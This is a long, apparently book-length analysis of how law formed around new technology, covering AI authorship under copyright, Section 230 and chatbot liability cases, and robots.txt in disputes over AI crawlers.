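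American courts have so far ruled on an easier question. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the 1976 Act requires a human author.

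One of the court's reasons shows how an office's practice can become law. The judges noted that the Office had consistently taken "author" to mean a human before 1976, and wrote, "we infer that Congress adopted the agency's longstanding interpretation" when it used the word again (the passage appears in Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Copyright For AI-Created Artwork*). The Office had written in its annual report for 1965, a year after it began accepting programs, that the crucial question about a work made with a computer was whether the machine had merely assisted a human author. Nobody was disputing that statement in 1965, but the practice it was part of helped decide a case sixty years later.

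On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That ended Thaler's case but did not endorse the appeal court's reasoning, and the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

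The holding is also narrow. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) points out that the court did not rule out registration for every AI-generated work. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* describes Thaler as prompting the system, so he might have claimed to be the author himself. But he named only the machine on the form, and the appeal court refused to consider the argument that he was the author because he raised it too late.

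### How much human input is enough

Jason Allen's lawsuit against the Office raises the harder question. Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He wrote more than 600 prompts and says he spent over 100 hours prompting, choosing among hundreds of versions, and editing. The Office refused to register the picture.

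Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph. Nelson used the same case in 1965 to argue that programs were writings. The Office replies that copyright protects only the expressive elements a human made.

The comparison with photography does not clearly favour either side. In *Sarony* the Court emphasised that the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume, background and light before taking the picture. Someone who writes a prompt has much less control over such details. But a wildlife photographer may take hundreds of pictures of an animal that nobody can direct, keep the best one, and own the copyright in it. Allen's case is stronger if choosing and refining can count as authorship than if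 an author must determine what the picture looks like in the first place.

In August 2025, Allen asked the federal trial court in Colorado to rule without a trial, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The U.S. Copyright Office made the same request in January 2026, in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*. The case was still undecided in July 2026, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*.

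A second American case is about Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon drum with a baseball bat. It is one of the "Italian brainrot" characters, which are AI-generated and popular with children. An Indonesian man known as Noxa made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts, and Do Big Studios used it in a hit video game. When Mementum Lab, a French company that represents Noxa, asked for a licence fee, the studio sued and argued that nobody owns the character. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* quotes Mementum's lawyer, Steven Stein, as replying that a drawing he made in 30 seconds could have copyright. That is true, but it doesn't answer the studio's argument, because the Office considers who determined what the picture looks like, not how long it took.

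This case may end without an answer, because Mementum has not tried to register a copyright in the United States and its own claim against the studio is for trademark infringement. LSJ's *Who owns brainrot* likewise describes the case, which is in the federal trial court for northern California, as a trademark lawsuit. A judge in Genoa, Italy, has already considered similar claims from the creators of some brainrot characters, who were trying to stop a line of trading cards. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the judge found in November 2026 that a ChatGPT session did not prove the creators were the characters' authors.

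Other countries have been more willing to allow copyright in AI-made works. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's copyright office also refused to accept an AI system as an author, but said that AI-generated work can have copyright. A 1988 British statute treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. In 2023 a court in Beijing upheld a man's copyright in an image he had made with an image generator, because he had chosen the prompts and settings. The United States therefore had other options, and the evidence for this is better than it is for software in 1964.

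### What could make the American practice harden or give way

The rule that an author must be human is much more secure than the rule that prompting is not authorship. An appeals court has supported the human-author rule, which dates from before the 1976 Act. The Office adopted the prompting rule only in 2023, so judges cannot infer that Congress approved it in 1976, and they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

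The Office would probably appeal a ruling for Allen. If one regional appeals court then sided with Allen and another with the Office, the Supreme Court would have good reason to take up the question. Other judges may rule on it before then, because people whom the Office turns down can now sue copiers. Courts seldom tested software owners' claims to copyright before the 1980 amendment.

Copyright in software became hard to reverse partly because so many companies came to rely on it. Routinely refusing copyright can also attract defenders, including businesses like Do Big Studios that profit from characters nobody owns. But these defenders may be fewer than the companies that want to own what they make with AI.

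The Office could also change its position as generators give users more control, because it tied its view of prompts to current tools. A new Register might also disagree with the current one, Shira Perlmutter, whom the Trump administration tried to dismiss. Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now* reports that the Supreme Court let her stay while her lawsuit continues. The administration kept asking the appeals court to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. A successor could rewrite the 2023 guidance fairly quickly but could not undo the *Thaler* ruling.

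The practice could also weaken without anyone changing it. The Office has about 125 examiners, according to Rosen, and they often can't tell from a file whether a person or a model made it. They depend on applicants to disclose their use of AI. Lying on an application is a crime, but if many applicants do it anyway, the register will fill with AI-made works that courts presume to be validly copyrighted.

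The human authorship requirement also applies to programs, so code that a model writes from a prompt may not get the copyright that the Office began offering programmers in 1964. Software companies that use such code therefore have a strong reason to want the Office, the courts or Congress to count prompting as authorship.

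## A trial ruling provokes a statute and an appeal court sets its reach: online forums and chatbots

Defamation law decides who must pay when a false statement damages somebody's reputation. The American rules for online statements go back to a few anonymous messages posted about a Long Island brokerage in October 1994.

### Newspapers and newsstands

Anyone who repeats a libel is normally as responsible for it as the person who first made it. A newspaper is liable for libels in the letters it prints because its editors chose them. Distributors, such as bookshops, libraries and newsstands, are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the libel. In a 1959 case about an obscene book, the Supreme Court reasoned that a bookseller who was liable for the contents of every book would stock only the ones he had inspected, and the public would lose access to the rest.

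A federal trial court in New York applied these rules to an online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), reproduced in Seltzer's course readings, *Software & Internet Law*. One of CompuServe's forums carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. The makers of a rival, Skuttlebut, sued CompuServe because Rumorville had called their product a "new start-up scam". An outside company managed the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before subscribers did. The judge compared the service to a library and threw out the libel claim because CompuServe neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements. The lawyer Mike Godwin thought the ruling might become a model for other courts because it was the first.

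Prodigy, a joint venture of IBM and Sears, advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a responsible newspaper. Software screened every message posted to its forums for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" could delete posts that broke the guidelines. In October 1994 an unknown user of its Money Talk forum called a share offering by the brokerage Stratton Oakmont a "major criminal fraud". The firm and its president sued Prodigy for $200 million.

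On 24 May 1995, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Stuart Ain ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to moderate its forums, though he agreed with the *Cubby* ruling and wrote that forums should generally count as distributors (Ain 1995). Prodigy objected that nobody could read the 60,000 messages its users posted each day. Under this rule, a service that deleted some offensive posts was responsible for every libel it missed, while one that deleted nothing was responsible only for libels it knew about. Ain thought the market would pay services for taking on the extra risk.

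He had not yet found Prodigy liable, since the brokerage still had to prove the rest of its case, which might have been difficult. The Securities and Exchange Commission had already investigated the brokerage, according to the press-freedom group RCFP's *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (1995), and the brokerage's founder, Jordan Belfort, was later convicted of securities fraud.

### A ruling that the parties could not erase

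Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop the suit in late October 1995. RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports that Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had injured the firm's reputation, though its lawyers denied that this was an apology. Accounts conflict on whether Prodigy also paid the firm. According to The Ethical Spectacle's *Chapter IV*, Prodigy claimed that it paid nothing, but the congressman who later wrote the law on the subject recalls a substantial payment.

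Prodigy also wanted the ruling removed, and the brokerage promised not to oppose its request, but the judge refused. In his December order in *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Svcs. Co*, Ain (1995) wrote that there was "a real need for some precedent" and that he would not remove the only New York ruling on the subject just because the parties had lost interest. Prodigy had offered new statements from two employees, one of whom said the court had a "false impression" of how much control the company exercised. Prodigy might have won if it had submitted these statements in time, but the facts in them had been available before the first ruling, and it gave no reason for leaving them out.

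Ain's decision bound no other judge, because New York's Supreme Court is the state's main trial court despite its name. *Online on Trial* (New Jersey Law Journal, 1995) reported that the decision had sent "a brief shudder through the Internet".

### Section 230

Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman from California, has said that he read about the ruling in a newspaper on a flight to Washington. He used both services and liked Prodigy's light moderation. Cox (2022) recalls in *Section 230* that he feared the ruling would push every service towards what he calls CompuServe's "anything goes" rule.

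Cox had another reason to write a bill. On 14 June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 for Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to post "indecent" material where children could see it. Cox says he had already decided to draft an alternative after studying Exon's proposal. He and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had recently agreed to look for new issues on which neither party had fixed views. Their bill of 30 June encouraged parents and services to filter material themselves. The digital-rights group EFF describes it as a direct response to *Stratton Oakmont*, but Cox's account suggests the case supplied one clause of a bill he would have written anyway.

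The House adopted the proposal by 420 votes to 4 on 4 August, ten weeks after Ain's ruling. Senators who had voted for Exon's text did not want to reverse themselves on pornography, so negotiators put both texts into the Telecommunications Act. President Clinton signed it in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's indecency rules the following year. Section 230 was a separate provision and survived, although it is still named after the Act that Cox and Wyden had meant to replace.

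Under the section's main clause, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This does not protect anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress explicitly meant to overturn the Prodigy ruling, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007). But the main clause does not mention distributors, so it was unclear whether a service was still liable for a libel it knew about.

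### What Zeran added

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the attack. It told buyers to ring "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's Seattle number, though Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement. He could not change the number because he ran a business from home. He phoned AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but more posts appeared. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

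Zeran sued AOL for acting slowly after he told it about the posts. He would have had a plausible case under the rule in *Cubby*. AOL argued that Section 230 protected it, and won before either side presented evidence. The federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states agreed with AOL in November 1997. Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, held that distributor liability is "merely a subset" of publisher liability, so Congress had abolished both.

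The judge reasoned that under defamation law only a publisher can be liable for a libel, and that a newsagent who knowingly sells one counts as a publisher. The judge also argued that a service that was liable after a complaint would have to investigate every complaint quickly. Anyone could silence a critic by complaining, because the service might be liable if it left the post up but would risk nothing by removing it. Services that screened posts would also learn of more libels and become liable for more of them, which would bring back the problem Congress had just solved.

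Critics reply that Congress was reacting to a ruling that depended on the difference between publishers and distributors, and that it chose the word "publisher". FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision meant to encourage services to screen and block material. A judge who objected to another appeals court's broad reading argued, in an opinion reproduced by Justia, that Congress intended to bar only defamation-type claims. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned the *Zeran* reading in 2020.

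The critics have a good case about what Congress had in mind in 1995, since Cox describes the threat as a penalty for moderating and does not complain of liability for known libels. Wilkinson's prediction about complaints has held up better. In 1998 Congress protected websites from copyright claims on condition that they take material down after a complaint, and people have used such complaints to remove lawful criticism. But large websites have managed to respond to these complaints, which undermines his claim that responding to notices would be an "impossible burden".

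Wilkinson's opinion did not bind courts elsewhere, but Seltzer writes that they almost universally followed it. The Florida Supreme Court followed it in *Doe v. AOL* in 2001, by four votes to three. The database vLex lists 346 cases that cite Wilkinson's opinion. The Texas Supreme Court considered Thomas's objections in 2021 but kept the established reading.

*Zeran*, one man's suit over a hoax, therefore passes all three tests more clearly than *Stratton Oakmont* does. The divided Florida court and American copyright law show that another outcome was possible, as does the European Union's decision in 2000 to make websites liable for unlawful posts they knew about and failed to remove. A different result in *Zeran* would have changed what the law meant without changing its wording. *Stratton Oakmont* was a weaker cause of what followed. Congress was already legislating about the internet,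 and the conflict between two New York courts would probably have reached it before long. Without the ruling, Congress might still have passed Section 230, perhaps a few years later and with different wording.

### Where the section stands after thirty years

Courts have been narrowing the protection without openly abandoning *Zeran*. Many recent plaintiffs say they are suing over a service's design rather than what its users posted. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that harmed a child's mental health. In April, Massachusetts' highest court ruled that Section 230 did not bar a similar suit against Meta over Instagram, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports. Meta has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review a similar Nevada ruling, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

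In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection, which makes the section less useful even where it applies. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that small services will have to pay for long lawsuits that they should eventually win, and will delete more of their users' posts to avoid them. Techdirt, on its *section 230* page, complains that the judges treated several of their own earlier statements about immunity as loose wording or passing remarks. *Zeran* had called the section an "immunity", but decades of use in opinions do not necessarily make that word part of a holding.

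Congress has debated repealing Section 230 more than it has acted. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has five sponsors from each party and would end the section two years after becoming law. In March 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on possible changes to the section, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). A week later, Senator Dick Durbin called for repeal, citing jury verdicts in New Mexico and California, as MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reports. Large businesses and millions of their users now depend on the section, whereas few did when the House passed it almost unanimously.

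### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers

A forum hosts what other people write, while a chatbot's provider runs the system that composes the answer. Cox himself thinks the section does not protect a company that helped create the content, according to Reason. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though his remark was not a ruling.

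AI companies could argue that a chatbot only rearranges what other people wrote. The Daily Journal argues that this defence should fail when the false claim appeared nowhere before the chatbot produced it, and cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also write sentences using words they have seen before. The defence would be stronger for a chatbot that accurately summarised a false newspaper story, but a ruling about LiveRamp, a data company that sold profiles of individuals, suggests that it might fail even then. The court treated LiveRamp as a creator of the profiles even though some of the information came from elsewhere. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, objects to the part of the court's reasoning that says a company loses protection by "shaping" content. The objection is understandable because moderators also shape content.

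The closest American rulings are from trial courts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring finds that they vary. In 2024 a federal court in northern California held that X did not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. The same court found in 2024 and again in March 2026 that Section 230 might not protect Meta when its AI tools help to write or alter advertisements. If other courts agree, the 2026 decision could expose any platform that offers advertisers such tools to liability, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). These are early rulings on whether a lawsuit may continue. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least at that stage.

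Whether Section 230 covers generative AI was still unsettled in July 2026, when the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson described recent cases as testing the section's boundaries. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from the section, but Congress did not pass the bill. AI companies have mostly avoided asking courts to decide the question. A lawyer told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, did not rely on Section 230 in its best-known case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* gives the plausible reason that a company that can win on other grounds has no need to risk a ruling that the section does not apply.

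### A bereavement fare and a chatbot companion

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case about a bereavement fare. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, and the airline's chatbot wrote that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal.

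Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

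The decision binds no other tribunal, and it may not even concern generative AI. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its own system worked. Lawyers cite the case because it was early and easy to explain. Its rule is also hard to argue with, since a company would be liable for the same mistake by a telephone agent. California now has a similar rule by statute: since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. (Liability for what AI agents do on other companies' websites raises further questions.)

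*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was far more serious. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her lawyers treated the chatbot as a badly designed product. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that this approach avoids both Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech.

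In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She allowed the product claims where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. Both conclusions were provisional, and evidence of how the system produces its answers could have changed her mind about speech.

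She never had to, because in January 2026 the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. There was no trial or appeal, so her preliminary order is the case's only contribution to the law on chatbots and speech.

A company that loses on Section 230 might hope for First Amendment protection instead, on the theory that words that are not its users' must be its own speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that features that generate new content could lose both protections. Conway's order shows how that could happen, because she treated the output as the company's responsibility without accepting that it was speech.

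### The first libel rulings

Mark Walters, a radio host, brought the first American libel suit against a chatbot's maker to reach judgment. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false claim that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist had been warned that ChatGPT could make errors and soon established that the claim was untrue. The court also found no negligence, no knowing or reckless falsehood and no damage to compensate.

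Several of those grounds depend on that one reader. A Munich court reached a different result in 2026 over the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, although none of the sources they cited did so. Techdirt's *liability* page reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and held Google directly responsible, because the summary was Google's own content and not a list of other people's pages. The court chose this stricter ground although Google might also have lost under the old rule for distributors, because it had not responded adequately when the publishers complained.

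Another American case is testing how plaintiffs could prove what an AI company knew. Public figures who sue for libel must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes Starbuck's theory as relying on the chatbot's alleged statements about Google. That is weak evidence, because a chatbot that invents facts about Starbuck can also invent facts about Google. A company's failure to act after a complaint would be much better proof, and relying on it would restore the importance that notice had before *Zeran*.

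### Which ruling could provoke a statute

Wyden and Cox (2023) compared the arrival of AI to 1995 and hoped that unfamiliar questions would again lead the parties to agree. Three things helped them in 1995. Ain's ruling threatened every service that moderated, a telecommunications bill was already moving through Congress, and a short clause could fix the problem. A large libel award against a chatbot's maker would threaten the AI industry in much the same way. But senators from both parties want to repeal Section 230, so Congress is unlikely to create a similar protection for AI companies.

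A decision in the companies' favour could provoke Congress more easily. If an appeals court held that Section 230 covers generated text, supporters of Hawley's exclusion would have a concrete example to cite and a bill already drafted. Deaths and violence put more pressure on Congress than false statements do. One case that could have this effect is a suit in Florida alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the federal court there to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

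*Garcia* has already affected legislation. Megan Garcia testified for a California bill on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by violations sue for damages. The legislature acted before any court had decided whether Character.AI was liable. *Moffatt* is unlikely to provoke legislation, because few people want to defend Air Canada's position.

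Settlements slow the making of precedent and affect which precedents courts make. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out that parties who are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable rule. A bereaved parent usually has one case and good reasons to accept an offer. The western appeals court's August decision may strengthen this tendency in its region. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must now usually either settle or continue to a final judgment before it can appeal. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can still appeal at once, as Zeran did.

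The chatbot cases so far fit Galanter's description, though there are too few to show a clear pattern. Character.AI and Google settled with the families. Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. OpenAI litigated the Walters case to judgment, and there the journalist who received the false statement had not believed it.

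## A voluntary convention becomes the accepted rule: robots.txt, open-source licences and browser cookies

Officials, judges and legislators made the rules for radio, software and online forums, but crawler operators and website administrators settled the first dispute about web crawlers themselves, on a mailing list in 1994. They agreed on a text file, robots.txt, which is still the usual way to ask crawlers to stay off a website.

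### What happened in 1994

In 1993 many websites ran on one small computer with a slow connection, so a crawler that followed every link quickly could shut out everybody else. That July, Putz (1993), in *WWW robots should be identified*, asked crawler operators to publish their addresses so that he could separate their visits from other people's. The same request has come back in disputes over whether AI agents must identify themselves to websites. Martijn Koster, of the British software company Nexor, wrote guidelines for crawler operators, which appear on The Web Robots Pages. He recommended fetching one page a minute rather than one a second, and preferably one every five minutes.

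On 25 February 1994 Koster went further and proposed a standard that would let administrators tell crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. His proposal, *Important* (Koster, 1994), was an email of fewer than 1,500 characters to www-talk, a mailing list for web developers. The standard needed no changes to servers or browsers, and he called it only a "partial solution". He expected no fundamental problems because the major crawler authors already favoured it. By 30 June most crawler authors on a separate mailing list had agreed on a text. Three days later *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994) reported that, for most crawlers in operation, the developers had either adopted the standard or promised to support it soon.

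Later accounts tend to blame a single crawler. In *Obituary*, a mock farewell to robots.txt, Fries writes that a faulty crawler called Websnarf crashed Koster's server on 1 February 1994. The name comes from the novelist Charles Stross, who told the story in a comment on *Can’t we talk to the humans and work together?*, a MetaFilter thread started by filthy light thief (2017). Stross recalled writing a crawler in 1993 to learn the programming language Perl and aiming it at a site on a very slow connection, whose angry administrator invented a protocol to keep it out. He did not name the administrator, and he described a clogged line rather than a crash. He also remembered the file being called robots.txt from the start, but according to Pierce (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, Koster's group first called it RobotsNotWanted.txt.

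Koster named no culprit at the time. The agreed text, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), refers to several incidents in 1993 and 1994 in which "certain robots" overloaded servers or fetched the same files repeatedly. Some crawlers had also visited pages that triggered an action, such as recording a vote. In *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995), Koster described a crash after an unnamed crawler made 170 requests in a row, but that happened the week he wrote the paper, about nine months after the standard. Stross's crawler may well have been one of the early offenders, but the popular version probably puts the crash in the wrong year.

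### How a crawler reads the file

A complete robots.txt file can be two lines long:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot is the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. A crawler that follows the convention requests this file before it fetches anything else on the site, and looks for a group of lines that begins with its name. If it finds none, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers. Each "Disallow" line gives the start of the addresses to avoid. Every address on a site starts with a slash, so these two lines close the whole site to GPTBot and don't affect other crawlers.

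The 2022 version of the standard covers several difficult cases, which Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, had to program into their own robots.txt reader. When two rules conflict, the crawler follows the longer one, or the one that allows access if they are the same length. A crawler that finds a group of rules addressed to it ignores the general group, so an owner who adds a lenient group for one crawler also exempts it from all the general restrictions. A crawler may visit any page if the server reports that there is no robots.txt file, but it must stay out of the site if a server error prevents it from reading the file.

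A robot may therefore visit any page the file doesn't forbid. Under the 1994 text, even an empty file meant that all robots could "consider themselves welcome". The file specifies only which robots may visit which pages, so an owner cannot allow a visit for one purpose and forbid it for another. Only the server's administrator can write the file, which the 1994 text acknowledged as a possible drawback for people who kept their documents on someone else's server. These limits mattered little while the problem was overloaded servers.

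### Why search engines complied without being forced to

The 1994 text said that nobody enforced the standard. But complying took little effort, and crawler authors were a small community that noticed bad behaviour. Koster wrote in 1995 of "considerable public pressure" to follow the standard. In October 1994 a www-talk member who signed as Dan warned another developer that ignoring Koster's guidelines would not please people on the net. He added that his company had needed only a few hours to build a crawler that visited no site more than once a minute.

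The file also helped people who ran crawlers. Some sites generated endless pages, each with a link to another one level down, and a crawler caught in such a "black hole" wasted its own computing time as well as the server's. Sites could use a line in robots.txt to steer crawlers away from these pages.

Search engines later had a stronger reason to follow robots.txt, because they depended on the goodwill of the sites they copied. The chief executive of the publishing platform Medium told Pierce that the arrangement with Google was "win-win", because Google downloads all of Medium's pages and sends back a great deal of traffic. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) also attributes compliance to technical usefulness and good relations with site owners. Google has an interest in presenting itself as responsible, but its explanation also fits the best-known case of an organisation abandoning the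 convention. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, sent sites little traffic and had little to lose by annoying them. In 2017 it stopped following robots.txt files because site owners had written them with search engines in mind.

The convention worked so well that nobody urgently needed an official standard. Koster wrote a formal draft in 1996, *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, but it lapsed, and the major search engines adopted the convention anyway. Inconsistency eventually revived the effort to standardise it. According to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019), developers had interpreted the rules somewhat differently for 25 years. Google's engineers then wrote the 2022 text, RFC 9309, with Koster. It covered only part of existing practice. Website owners had been using related instructions for individual pages since 1996, but a proposal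 to standardise those reached the IETF only in 2024, according to Illyes's *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2024).

### What AI training did to the bargain

A company that trains a model on a website's pages may never send the site a visitor. Medium's chief executive told Pierce that his company was getting "literally zero" in return from AI companies, and Medium began blocking their crawlers in 2023. OpenAI had published instructions for blocking its crawler, GPTBot, that year, but only after training the models that made it famous. Blocking a crawler does not remove pages from a model already trained on them.

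The share of sites that block AI crawlers depends heavily on what the sites publish. Pierce reports a count by Ben Welsh, an editor at Reuters, in which 606 of 1,156 news publishers had blocked GPTBot. Another study, from autumn 2023, found that 306 of the 1,000 most popular sites blocked GPTBot but only 28 blocked Anthropic's crawler. Part of the difference between the two crawlers must arise because site owners can't block a crawler by name if they have never heard of it.

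Young software companies want to be found and have less to protect. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of how visible websites are in AI search, read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026. Only 18 blocked a crawler that collects training data, and three blocked one that gathers pages for AI search. Another 467 had no file or one that did not mention any AI crawler. Some of these may have decided to allow everything, but many had probably never thought about it, and a rule that treats silence as permission applies to both groups alike.

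Asking bots to comply through robots.txt is also becoming less effective. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the files on their university's websites in controlled experiments and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The stricter the instruction, the less likely the bots were to follow it, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. The logs come from one institution, and bots that hide their identity are harder to count. Still, as one would expect of a courtesy, compliance was higher when less was asked. Search engines faced few instructions that hurt them, but an instruction to stay away entirely denies an AI company the content it wants.

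In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Its servers sit between a website and its visitors, so it can refuse a crawler's request, whereas robots.txt can only ask the crawler not to make one. Fries dates the death of robots.txt to that month, but the file is still in use. Cloudflare even devised a new line for it, called Content-Signal, which states separately whether a crawler may use a page for search, for AI answers and for training. The company announced that it would add the line to the files it manages for customers. Mehri and colleagues found such a line on 26 of their 569 sites, but they could not count refusals by Cloudflare's servers, which the file does not record.

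### A "keep off the grass" sign

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and the games site IGN, sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in training. One of its claims was that GPTBot had ignored its robots.txt files. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing a technological measure, such as the encryption on a film, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was such a measure.

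On 15 December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed this claim. He wrote that robots.txt no more controls access to a website than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler needs no password or key to get past the file.

Ziff Davis tried again with new allegations about industry custom. It said that reputable companies set up their crawlers to obey the file automatically, and that OpenAI had publicly encouraged websites to rely on it. It also alleged that OpenAI's employees had then found that compliance hindered their work, and that the company had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, assumed for the purpose of the motion that all this was true and still refused to let the claim proceed. The file is a request that works only if the crawler's maker chooses to heed it, and compliance by reputable makers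 does not make it a barrier. Thirty years of compliance did not help the claim, because the test under this statute is how a measure works, not how people usually respond to it.

This was one trial judge's reading of one statute. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, doubts that even Ziff Davis expected to win on this claim. He found only 17 cases in a large legal database that mention robots.txt or its equivalents, and considers it an open question whether crawlers must obey it. A website might still argue that a crawler trespassed on its computers or broke the federal law against unauthorised access. But the Supreme Court suggested in 2021 that access to a computer depends on whether a "gate" is up or down, and a company that scrapes websites can now cite Stein's ruling to argue that robots.txt is not a gate.

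American courts have sometimes given weight to an owner's failure to use such tools. In 2006 a trial court in Nevada ruled against Blake Field, a writer who had sued Google for showing stored copies of his pages. Field knew of an instruction that would have prevented this and deliberately left it out, so the court found that he had given implied permission. In 2013 a trial court in New York refused to apply that reasoning to Meltwater, a news-monitoring service, because doing so would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying. Under these rulings, robots.txt may help to show what an owner permitted or what a crawler's operator knew, but it creates no duty on its own.

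### How the file entered European rules

The European Union has given robots.txt a stronger role. Its 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy works for automated analysis without permission unless the owner has validly reserved the right, for example by "machine-readable means" for works online. The AI Act of 2024 requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

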